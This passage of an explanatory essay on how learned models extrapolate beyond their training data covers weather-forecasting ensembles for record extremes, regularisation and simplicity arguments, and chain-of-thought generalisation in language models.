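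The learned ensembles' advantage also depends on the reference data. Against ERA5, they were close to the physics-based ensemble. They did better on records at noon Greenwich time but had worse Brier scores at midnight. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which the learned models had not directly trained on. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. But 50% to 52% of station records still exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, while 62% to 63% exceeded every member of the physics-based one. Grid cells average over local peaks, which may explain some of these misses.

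### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts as the weather moves further beyond the record. They compared four learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), with the European centre's ensemble on weather from 2022. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. They measured the depth of a heat record by dividing its margin over the previous record by the standard deviation of the yearly maxima for that place and month. If July maxima at some location have a standard deviation of 1.5°C, a temperature 3°C above the July record has a depth of 2.

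The table gives the range of improvements in the threshold-weighted score over the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, scored against ERA5.

| Extreme | Threshold at the record | Threshold at a depth of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18.0% to 34.4% | 55.1% to 61.7% |
| Cold | 33.7% to 40.6% | 20.0% to 41.5% |

For wind two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 15.7% to 18.9% better at the record than the physics-based ensemble, while GenCast-mini scored 29.1% worse. Their advantage shrank for deeper records and longer lead times. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

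The growing advantage for heat is less impressive than it looks. At a depth of 2, only 28 combinations of grid cell and time remained, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the learned ensembles' advantage came from fewer false alarms. Even at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is different from predicting the records that do happen.

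The ERA5 records may also put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage, because its model's climate differs slightly from ERA5's. When Van Velthoven's group scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0 instead, the three learned ensembles that start from ERA5 were generally worse than the physics-based one at the heat record, though most were better at temperatures further above the record.

### Is a local record outside the training range?

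A new local record is an output outside the previous range for one place and month. Whether a weather model must extrapolate to predict it depends on the input, which is the state of the whole atmosphere a few hours earlier. Many of these models scale each variable by its global average and spread, so 40°C is extreme for London but within the range of the training data as a whole. A record for January may even be lower than an ordinary July temperature in the same grid cell. The atmosphere can also be in a state unlike those in the training data without breaking any record.

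*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines a storm over Dubai in April 2024 that brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The highest value for that area in the training period was 33 mm, but GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. That forecast was still within the range of the training data as a whole, which contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

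Sun and colleagues use "translocation" to mean learning from similar events in other regions rather than extrapolating from weaker local ones. They calculated how small changes to the input would affect GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later, and found effects from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific. These effects are only indirect evidence of translocation. A direct test would require removing the similar storms from the training data and retraining GraphCast, which was too expensive.

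### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

The group had already run such a test on FourCastNet, an older model that needs less computing power. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every training sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size that kept the strong cyclones and left out other samples at random. Two more sets left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these sets and on the full data, then tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below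 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The networks trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data predicted the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down. These networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

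Sun and colleagues chose the storms by their outcome, so the selection effect may explain why even the fully trained networks underestimated the storms' strength. It does not explain the large gap between the networks, because all of them were tested on the same storms.

Training on strong cyclones from other ocean basins helped networks forecast strong cyclones in the western Pacific. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and they did about as well as the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. Overall, they did worse than the fully trained networks but much better than networks trained on no strong tropical cyclones.

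Many storms outside the tropics in the training data had pressures below 988 hPa, but they did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. In the tropics, winds become much stronger as the pressure falls, while in the middle latitudes this link is weaker. The training data therefore included low pressure, but not in combination with the winds and other conditions of a strong tropical cyclone. All the networks also failed to reproduce the physical balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone. The fully trained ones were no better at this, so this failure does not explain why the others could not forecast strong tropical cyclones.

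### Underestimation inside the training range

Learned models also underestimate extremes that lie within their global training range. Sun and colleagues selected the five heaviest rainfall events from 2020 to 2023 in storms similar to the one over Dubai. Each brought about 90 mm or more in 12 hours, well below the training maximum of 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

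Part of this shortfall probably arises because the storms were chosen for having turned out extreme. Sun's group points to the rarity of such storms in the training data and to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns better than fine detail. Uncertainty about where the heaviest rain will fall also smooths the forecasts, because training penalises a misplaced peak both where the model predicted rain and where the rain fell.

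FuXi's forecasts for Dubai also suggest that smoothing can be mistaken for a cap on predicted rainfall. Its forecast five days ahead peaked at about 25 mm, below the local training maximum of 33 mm. Its forecast one day ahead peaked at 44 mm, which a fixed cap at that maximum would have ruled out.

### What the ensemble studies leave open

The ensemble studies compare whole forecasting systems, and neither separates extrapolation from translocation. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits do not currently make the learned ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat. They suggest retraining the models without extreme events, as in the FourCastNet experiment.

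Their evidence comes from one year and one variable. Temperature varies smoothly over space and time, while tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall have sharper peaks and provide fewer cases. The European centre has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues include wind, but on a grid too coarse to show local peaks. They also use the same record for every model, although its distance from the training data differs between models, because WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021 and GenCast-mini on data up to 2018.

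Published reviews have not yet settled whether physics-based or data-driven models forecast records better. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 peer-reviewed studies and finds that physics-based models generally still do better on records. Only a few of the studies address records explicitly, and almost all evaluations of records use deterministic models. The review excludes preprints, so it does not cover the replies of October 2026. Messori and colleagues recommend starting all models from the same data and scoring them against an independent reference, such as weather stations. According to Physics World, Zhang's group is now extending its own evaluation to probabilistic models.

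## Regularisation and simplicity as remedies

Most of the models described so far predicted held-back data from their training range well and went wrong only beyond it, so they did not overfit in the usual sense. Still, the standard advice for a model that predicts badly on new data is to make it smaller, smoother or simpler. Regularisation does this during training by steering the fit towards small weights or smooth functions. People apply the same idea when they choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, a principle called parsimony.

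### Weight penalties, early stopping and dropout

A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. Ridge regression is the simplest example. For a line through the origin with slope b, it minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − bxᵢ)² + λb²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

b = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ xᵢ² + λ).

Suppose the data are five exact points on the line y = 2x, at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so that Σxᵢyᵢ is 5 and Σxᵢ² is 2.5. Without a penalty, the fitted slope is 5/2.5, or 2. With λ = 0.25, it is 5/(2.5 + 0.25), or about 1.818. The penalty shrinks every prediction by about 9%, so the error is 0.18 at x = 1, 1.8 at x = 10 and 18 at x = 100.

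Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on held-back data stops falling. If training starts from a slope of 0 and each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to 2, the slope after eight steps is 1.80. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. In the example, switching off the input one time in eleven and scaling it up by 10% the rest of the time to compensate has, on average, exactly the same effect as λ = 0.25.

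All three methods pull the slope towards zero here. This is meant to reduce the effect of noise, so with exact data from a straight line it only does harm.

### Bias and variance

Noise in the responses makes the fitted slope vary from one dataset to the next. The slope's expected squared error is its variance across datasets plus the square of its bias, which is the difference between the average fitted slope and the true slope. The table gives the squared bias and the variance for the five inputs above when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

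| Penalty λ | Average slope | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

A small penalty adds a little bias and removes more variance. The best penalty for a single slope is the noise variance divided by the square of the true slope, which is 0.25 here.

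Elton points out that the bias-variance trade-off concerns error within the training distribution, not extrapolation. In this example, however, the same penalty is best at every x, inside or outside the training range, because the expected squared error of a prediction is x² times that of the slope. At x = 10, this penalty lowers the expected squared error slightly, from 40 to 36.

The agreement no longer holds when there are more features. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated features with the same spread as before, and only the first has any effect, with a slope of 2. The other nine fitted slopes are noise, so a strong penalty helps by shrinking them. The error inside the training range depends on all ten slopes, but far out along the first feature it depends almost entirely on the first slope.

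| Penalty λ | Squared error of all ten slopes | Squared error at x₁ = 10, other features at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 110 |

A penalty of 2.5 works best in the training range, where it halves the error. At x₁ = 10, the same penalty nearly triples the error because the average fitted slope is 1 instead of 2.

Cross-validation estimates the error inside the training range, so it would tend to choose a penalty near 2.5, which would be right for that range. It can't give the first feature more importance, because it never scores a prediction at x₁ = 10. Even with one feature, the bias is hard to notice inside the training range. An error of 0.18 in the slope adds 0.017 to the average squared error at the five training inputs, where the noise contributes 1, but it adds 3.3 at x = 10. More data makes a fixed penalty matter less, so this harm shrinks as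 long as the true relationship is a straight line.

A regularisation penalty cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. When several continuations fit the training data equally well, the penalty, rather than the data, determines which one is selected, namely the one with the smallest weights or the gentlest curves. For example, a stronger weight penalty tends to flatten a ReLU network's straight-line predictions outside the training range, which helps only if the true function flattens there too.

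### Double descent

In the classical picture, adding parameters first lowers the test error and then raises it as the model begins to fit noise. In many large models, the error falls again as the number of parameters keeps growing, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks when the model has about as many parameters as examples. Typically, only one set of weights then fits every example, including the noise, and it often contains very large weights. With more parameters, many sets of weights fit, and training tends to find one with small weights, so a huge network may need no explicit penalty.

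So the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting. Double descent is much less informative about extrapolation, because the usual curves plot error on test data from the training distribution. Elton takes double descent as a sign that these models work mostly by local interpolation between dense training examples, which would help explain why they fail outside the range of those examples.

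*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) studies ridge regression when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Its results hold in the limit of many features and examples. If the inputs shift but their relationship to the output stays the same, the best penalty is still positive when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples, it can be negative, for instance when the test inputs vary most along the features that matter most. A negative penalty enlarges the coefficients, which can help here because choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the training data already shrinks them, even with a penalty of zero.

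If the relationship itself changes, a negative penalty can be best even with few features. Suppose the slope is 2 across the five training points but 2.2 in the conditions where people use the model. A penalty of −0.23 then gives the right slope.

Patil and colleagues also prove that double descent disappears if the penalty always has the best value for the test distribution. The error then never rises as the number of examples per feature grows, even when the test distribution is shifted. However, someone who has only training data can tune the penalty only for the training distribution, and the best penalties for the two distributions may even have opposite signs.

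### A penalty that did help outside the range

Some penalties greatly improve extrapolation. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) models a physical system's rates of change as the sum of a formula and a neural network. The formula is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed library, such as powers and sines, and the network should supply only what the library cannot express. One penalty keeps the formula short by shrinking its coefficients. The usual second penalty keeps the network's output small.

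These two penalties interfere with each other. Suppose the true law is the sum of two unrelated library functions, each with a coefficient of 1. If the formula's penalty has a strength of 0.5 and the network's a strength of 1, the best compromise gives the formula coefficients of 0.5. The network supplies another 0.25 of each function, and the last 0.25 stays unexplained. The network has therefore learned part of a law that the formula could have expressed in full, and only the formula is sure to continue that law correctly outside the training data. To prevent this, Richter and Kilbertus penalise the overlap between the network's output and each library function, measured on the training data.

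They tested this on a simulated pendulum with damping and three extra forces that the library lacked. Errors in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Formula only | Formula and small network | Formula and non-overlapping network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, training conditions | 0.74 | 0.31 | 3.65 |
| Motion, first test outside | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Rates of change, second test outside | 34.00 | 7.90 | 0.02 |

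The overlap penalty cut the error in the last row by a factor of several hundred but made no real difference in the second row. Its fit in training conditions was more than ten times worse than the small network's. On the last test, the ordinary small-network penalty did worse than two mainly neural methods, which scored 0.94 and 1.02.

The benefit was smaller in other tests. For an oscillator with two stable regions, Richter and Kilbertus trained on one region and tested on the other. The average errors were 11.0, 7.5 and 4.9 for the three methods, in the same order as before, but the first two varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. When the system's parameters changed instead, the three methods performed about equally. When the library missed most of the pendulum's dynamics, all three performed badly.

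Similarly, the graph networks described earlier needed a penalty on their weights to find shortest paths almost exactly. In both experiments, the model already contained a part that could do the right calculation, and the penalty pushed training towards using it. Someone still had to supply that part, and simplicity is the next candidate for a way to choose it automatically.

### Three measures of simplicity

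The most common measure of simplicity is the number of adjustable parameters. It works well for polynomials, where each extra degree adds a coefficient and lets the curve fit more patterns. But as Sterkenburg (2023) notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the family sin(αx) has only one parameter, and varying α can reproduce every yes-or-no labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. The count also depends on how the parameters are written. For example, two parameters with values 0.12 and 0.34 can be stored as one by interleaving their digits to give 0.1324.

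The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. Its most general form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen computer. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every output, and its value depends on the choice of computer. Any hypothesis that is short in one language is long in some other language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any set of prior probabilities can count as a preference for simplicity, since one can always give the most likely hypotheses the shortest codes.

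The length of a formula, measured in symbols, depends on which symbols are available. If sine is one of them, sin(x) is about as short as a formula can be. With only addition and multiplication, sin(x) requires an infinite series, while its degree-9 Taylor polynomial is short. With only sines and cosines of whole multiples of x, sin(x) is a single term, and matching the polynomial between −π and π takes infinitely many.

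Even within one language, two hypotheses can be equally simple. The power law axᵇ and the exponential abˣ each have two parameters and the same number of symbols. Yet they can nearly agree on a training range and differ enormously beyond it, as x² and 4^(x−1) do in the earlier example.

### Sparse regression on a sine and a polynomial

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a procedure for finding a formula with few terms. The user supplies a library of candidate functions, such as 1, x and x². SINDy fits a weighted sum of them, removes the terms with small coefficients, and refits the rest.

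Aguilar and colleagues applied it to noise-free data between −π and π and tested the resulting formulas between π and 3π.

| Source of the data | Candidate functions | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Powers of x | 0.0% | Over 9,999% |
| Sine | sin x and cos x | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Degree-9 Taylor polynomial | Powers of x | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In all three cases, SINDy found a formula that fits almost perfectly inside the range. When it used powers of x, it extrapolated perfectly from the polynomial data and failed completely on the sine data. The polynomial it fitted to the sine had an error of 42.5% compared with the Taylor polynomial, the usual textbook approximation, although it is about as good inside the range.

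Putting both kinds of function in the library would not guarantee the right choice. A single sine term is shorter than a polynomial with five terms, so a preference for short formulas would favour the sine whenever noise hides the small difference between them. That choice would be right only if the data came from the sine. The success of symbolic regression on the school problems in *TabularMath* also depended on assumptions that matched the data, since its building blocks were the operations that such problems use.

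### Occam's razor in learning theory

The most careful defence in machine learning of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, comes from statistical learning theory, which measures the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses instead of a single one. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane in two and infinite for the family sin(αx). The VC dimension stays the same if the hypotheses are rewritten in another language.

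For a class with VC dimension d and m training examples, the theory guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + c√((d − log δ)/m),

where c is a constant. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.08 for d = 3 and 0.32 for d = 100. If d is infinite, there is no such guarantee. Sterkenburg builds the following argument on this result:

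1. To have a guarantee that training error indicates true error, and that the learner will find nearly the best hypothesis in its class, one must keep the class simple.
2. One should aim for these guarantees.
3. Therefore one should aim to keep the class simple.

The argument does not assume that the truth is simple, and its conclusion does not favour simple individual hypotheses. By this standard, a class of ten wildly wiggling polynomials, chosen before seeing the data, is as good as a class of ten straight lines.

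Modern networks belong to classes too rich for this first argument. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, therefore defends a second rule, which is to trade fit for simplicity. The learner divides a rich class, such as all polynomials, into a sequence of simpler ones, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that rises with the VC dimension. The argument has the same shape:

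1. To have guarantees of this kind for a rich class, one must trade fit for simplicity.
2. One should aim for these guarantees.
3. Therefore one should trade fit for simplicity.

Sterkenburg concedes that nobody has fully proved the first premise, because another method, perhaps cross-validation, might provide similar guarantees.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objects that for every domain where a simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the reverse is true. Sterkenburg accepts this, noting that the guarantees are relative to the chosen class and that the best hypothesis in a simple class may still be bad. The philosopher John Norton argues that "simplicity" merely stands in for particular facts about a domain, so an ordering from simple to complex works only if it matches those facts. Sterkenburg replies that starting with simple classes and moving to richer ones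 as data accumulate can be a good strategy even if the truth is complex.

This reply is convincing inside the training range, where further data will eventually reveal that a class is too simple, but it does not carry over to extrapolation. Both arguments depend on the training examples and the new cases coming from the same distribution, and Sterkenburg names distribution shift as a threat to the results. Norton's objection still holds outside the range, where no data arrive to reveal a bad choice of class and success therefore depends entirely on whether the class suits the domain.

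### Universal induction

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, offers a more ambitious defence of simplicity that does not assume a fixed distribution. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that some version of it is the only known answer to a problem that ordinary learning theory does not solve.

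They illustrate the problem with whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around after 18 like the hours on a clock. An unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at 0. But

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits all three points too, and it predicts 9 at 0. One might prefer the first function because it belongs to the small class of straight lines, which has 361 members, while there are 130,321 polynomials of degree 3 or less. But the second function also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Learning theory recommends a small class without giving any reason to prefer one of these two.

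Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data alone do not favour any prediction for an unseen input, so every learner needs a bias.
2. Past experience cannot be the ultimate source of the bias, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and needs a bias of its own.
3. No absolute measure of simplicity can supply it, because any preference can be written as a preference for short descriptions.
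4. Some predictors are accessible from what we already know, and others would need information that we do not have.
5. Therefore we should favour programs that are short given everything we already know.

They support the conclusion by proving that another predictor can do better than this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its own code contains additional information about the data.

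This makes sense of the braking example. A braking distance proportional to the square of the speed is a very short hypothesis to someone who knows mechanics, since it follows from a constant braking force, but it is only one curve among many to someone who has just the table. The information for the extrapolation comes from background knowledge that existed before anyone looked at the table.

The method has two limits as a practical remedy. First, nobody can compute its predictions, although Ebtekar's group thinks the strongest current AI systems may roughly approximate them. Second, the theorem bounds how much worse the method can do than a rival over a whole sequence of data, but it does not ensure that the first predictions beyond a boundary are right. For example, if a program for the sine and a program for the polynomial agree up to π, both would keep substantial weight until data from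 beyond π arrived.

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, reject the approach because they think nobody can construct suitable prior weights beforehand. They use swans to illustrate the wider problem. A random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe, however large, would have been 100% white, because the black ones lived in Australia. The only protection against this error was a prior theory that the colour of swans might depend on location.

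### Doubts about picking the simplest hypothesis

The economists Dominitz and Manski study identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that do not shrink as a sample grows. Extrapolation is such a problem if the additional data come from the same range. Their paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes three objections to Occam's razor. People differ enormously in what they mean by "simple". Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Advocates of the razor rarely explain why a scientist should pick only one of the hypotheses that fit the data.

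The third objection suggests a practical alternative to choosing one hypothesis, which is to report the predictions of all the plausible hypotheses that fit the data. For example, a user who sees what both the sine and its polynomial predict beyond π can tell how little the data determine there. This still requires an assumption, because without one the list of hypotheses is endless and the range of predictions is unlimited. Dominitz and Manski prefer weak assumptions that people find credible, even if they leave a wide range. The bounds on derivatives described earlier are an example.

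François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, holds that Occam's razor works against extrapolation. As Elton reports the argument, the simplest model that performs well on the training data is unlikely to do well in new situations. The reasoning seems to be that such a model leaves out everything it did not need in training, and new situations may require some of it. For example, if every brake test took place on a dry road, the simplest model would ignore the road surface and fail on wet roads.

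The danger is real, but the simplest fit is not always the worst. For exact data from y = 2x, the simplest fit is right everywhere, and SINDy's short polynomial was right for the polynomial data. Chollet proposes that a model keep information that looks superfluous in training. This helps only if the model keeps the right information, and we cannot tell from dry-road data whether that is the road surface or the car's colour.

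### Hard-to-vary explanations

The physicist David Deutsch calls Occam's razor a misconception and proposes instead that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its parts and still account for what it explains. His standard example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. The myth is very simple, but another god or another mood would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation derives the seasons by geometry from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and apart from the angle of the tilt there is little to adjust. It also extrapolates, since someone who had never left Greece could use it to work out that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

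Elton tries to make the criterion measurable for learned models by separating two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much a model's internals can change without changing its predictions. He suggests measuring it by the size of the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data equally well, but notes that this is hard to calculate. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. He proposes measuring it by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data. Like Kolmogorov complexity, this length cannot be computed exactly.

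External variability is also hard to use as a guide to extrapolation because measuring it requires the new data, so a user learns the answer only after the extrapolation has succeeded or failed. Judging it beforehand by counting adjustable numbers can mislead. A wave has three (its height, frequency and starting point) and a polynomial of degree 9 has ten, so the wave is harder to vary by this count, but it would be the wrong choice for data from the Taylor polynomial.

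Deutsch's criterion is more useful for scientific theories than for curves because it includes consistency with established knowledge. For example, an explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis also has to agree with the Sun's height at noon and the length of the day at every latitude. These observations extend well beyond the temperature records of one country, so they supply some of the information that the training range lacks.

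### Short formulas in physics

The best evidence that simplicity helps with extrapolation comes from physics, where short formulas have correctly described things their discoverers had not observed. Elton lists some of these successes. Newton's laws held in many settings Newton had never experienced, general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight before anyone had measured it, and physicists predicted black holes and antimatter before observing them.

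*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) describes an early case that closely resembles modern curve fitting. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi recorded 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres before it disappeared in the Sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted these observations with an orbit that had six adjustable numbers and predicted where Ceres would reappear.

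Gauss's prediction worked because he took the form of the orbit from Kepler's laws, which rested on many years of observations of planets, and not because the orbit has only six adjustable numbers. Two quadratic curves in time, one for each coordinate of a position in the sky, also have six adjustable numbers between them. They might fit a few weeks of observations closely, but after that they would increase or decrease without limit.

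Ceres also fits another short formula. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, are close to 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. (Mercury, at 0.4, needs the second term to be zero.) The formula then held for two newly discovered objects. Uranus, discovered in 1781, was close to the predicted distance for n = 6, and Ceres filled the gap at n = 3. Neptune, discovered in 1846, was not at the distance predicted for n = 7. The table compares the formula with Kepler's third law, by which a planet's period in years is its distance to the power 1.5.

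| Planet | Actual distance | Titius-Bode distance | Actual period (years) | Period from Kepler's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 9.5 | 10.0 | 29 | 29 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 19.6 | 84 | 84 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 38.8 | 165 | 165 |

Kepler's third law and the Titius–Bode law are both short formulas that fitted the planets known when they were proposed. Kepler's law also holds for Neptune, but the Titius–Bode law overestimates Neptune's distance from the Sun by 29%. People remember Kepler's law and mostly forget the Titius–Bode law, which makes short formulas seem more reliable outside the data they were fitted to than they have been.

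Sometimes the longer formula extrapolates better. Newton's kinetic energy, ½mv², agrees with every measurement at everyday speeds. Einstein's formula,

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

is longer and gives practically the same values there. At 80% of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives 0.32mc² and Einstein's gives 0.67mc², which is the correct value. Someone who had only slow-moving objects to measure and chose the shorter formula would have been wrong by more than half.

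Einstein derived the longer formula from the principle that the speed of light is the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, not from measurements of kinetic energy. Kepler's law has similar support, because it follows from the way gravity weakens with distance, which is the same at Neptune as at Saturn. No known law fixes the spacing of the planets so exactly.

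## Large pretrained models and what counts as outside the training data

The short formulas that extrapolated well in physics relied on knowledge from outside the measurements. Large language models acquire a great deal of such knowledge in training. They are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict each token, a short piece of text, from the ones before it. In 2026 these models settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. It is unclear how this fits with the failures of small networks outside their training range, or even what that range is for a language model.

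### Why the boundary is hard to find

It is harder to tell whether a case is outside the training data for a language model than for a model trained on a table of braking distances, where anyone can look up the fastest speed. Companies seldom publish the full text that their language models trained on, and nobody could read it all. Searching it for exact matches would not help much, since almost any long passage is new word for word. As with the magnesium compounds, whether a case counts as new depends on how one describes it.

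A problem can also be new to a model even though the model was trained on every step needed to solve it. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. Translating directly from English to German is outside its training distribution. If it writes out the French translation first, each step is a task it was trained on.

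Müller and colleagues studied a simpler kind of recombination, in which they knew the training distribution exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial datasets. Each dataset came from a function l picked at random from a fixed set. The network received some data points D and had to predict the response y at a new input x. The ideal prediction is a weighted average over the functions in the set,

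p(y | x, D) = Σ_l p(y | x, l) p(l | D),

in which a function gets more weight the better it explains the data points.

The group trained one network on level sine waves and on straight lines. It could then follow a gently sloping sine wave, which had never occurred in training, because an average of waves and lines can slope and oscillate at once. Averaging worked less well for another network, which was trained on functions with a single step, up or down. An average of two such functions can go up and then down again, but each one alone fits part of such data very badly, so both got little weight and the prediction was much too flat. With even less likely data, the network departed from the ideal average and predicted roughly the value of the nearest data point.

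More data can make this worse. Suppose half the coins in training land heads 30% of the time and the other half 60%, but the real coin is fair. Before any tosses, the ideal prediction is a 45% chance of heads. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of the 60% coin, so the prediction rises to almost exactly 60%, and the error grows from 5 percentage points to about 10.

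### What carries over from small networks

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which are small MLPs applied to each position separately. Rocha and colleagues argue that an output inherits the limits of only the fitted components that helped to compute it. They therefore consider it too general to say that language models inherit the limits of MLPs.

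Those limits take a different form for text, because tokens come from a fixed list. A larger number in a sum appears as a longer string of familiar digits. Most transformers also contain normalisation layers, which prevent runaway growth in activations. An input can therefore fall outside a language model's training range by being longer or combining tokens in new ways, but hardly by containing a token with an unusually large value.

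Models trained on sequences of one length do have trouble with longer ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this. The model did not see position encodings beyond the training length, and its attention patterns are suited to that length. The paper models the error as growing with the gap between the training and test lengths. The failures of small transformers on longer sequences in the earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation.

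Rocha's group quotes a stronger claim from an earlier study. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on altered school mathematics problems and concluded that they "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" but replicate steps from their training data. Those results are now dated because they describe older models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked the leading models a few years ago for being unable to multiply numbers reliably, and that by mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

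### Longer problems, one step at a time

Much of the improvement came from having models write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Liang and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on problems longer than those in training. Each problem gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, a string of six symbols and a list of operations to carry out in order, such as reversing the string, rotating it or removing duplicates. The training sets contained roughly equal numbers of steps, arranged in chains of different lengths. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

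| Chains in training | Writes out steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Written steps helped enormously, but accuracy still fell as problems got longer. If every step were as reliable as in the three-step problems, the model trained on three-step chains would solve 0.993³, or 98%, of the nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. By the same calculation, the model trained on single steps would solve 77%, but it solved 22%. So the individual steps became less reliable in longer problems, presumably because a step in the middle of a long problem looks different from anything in training.

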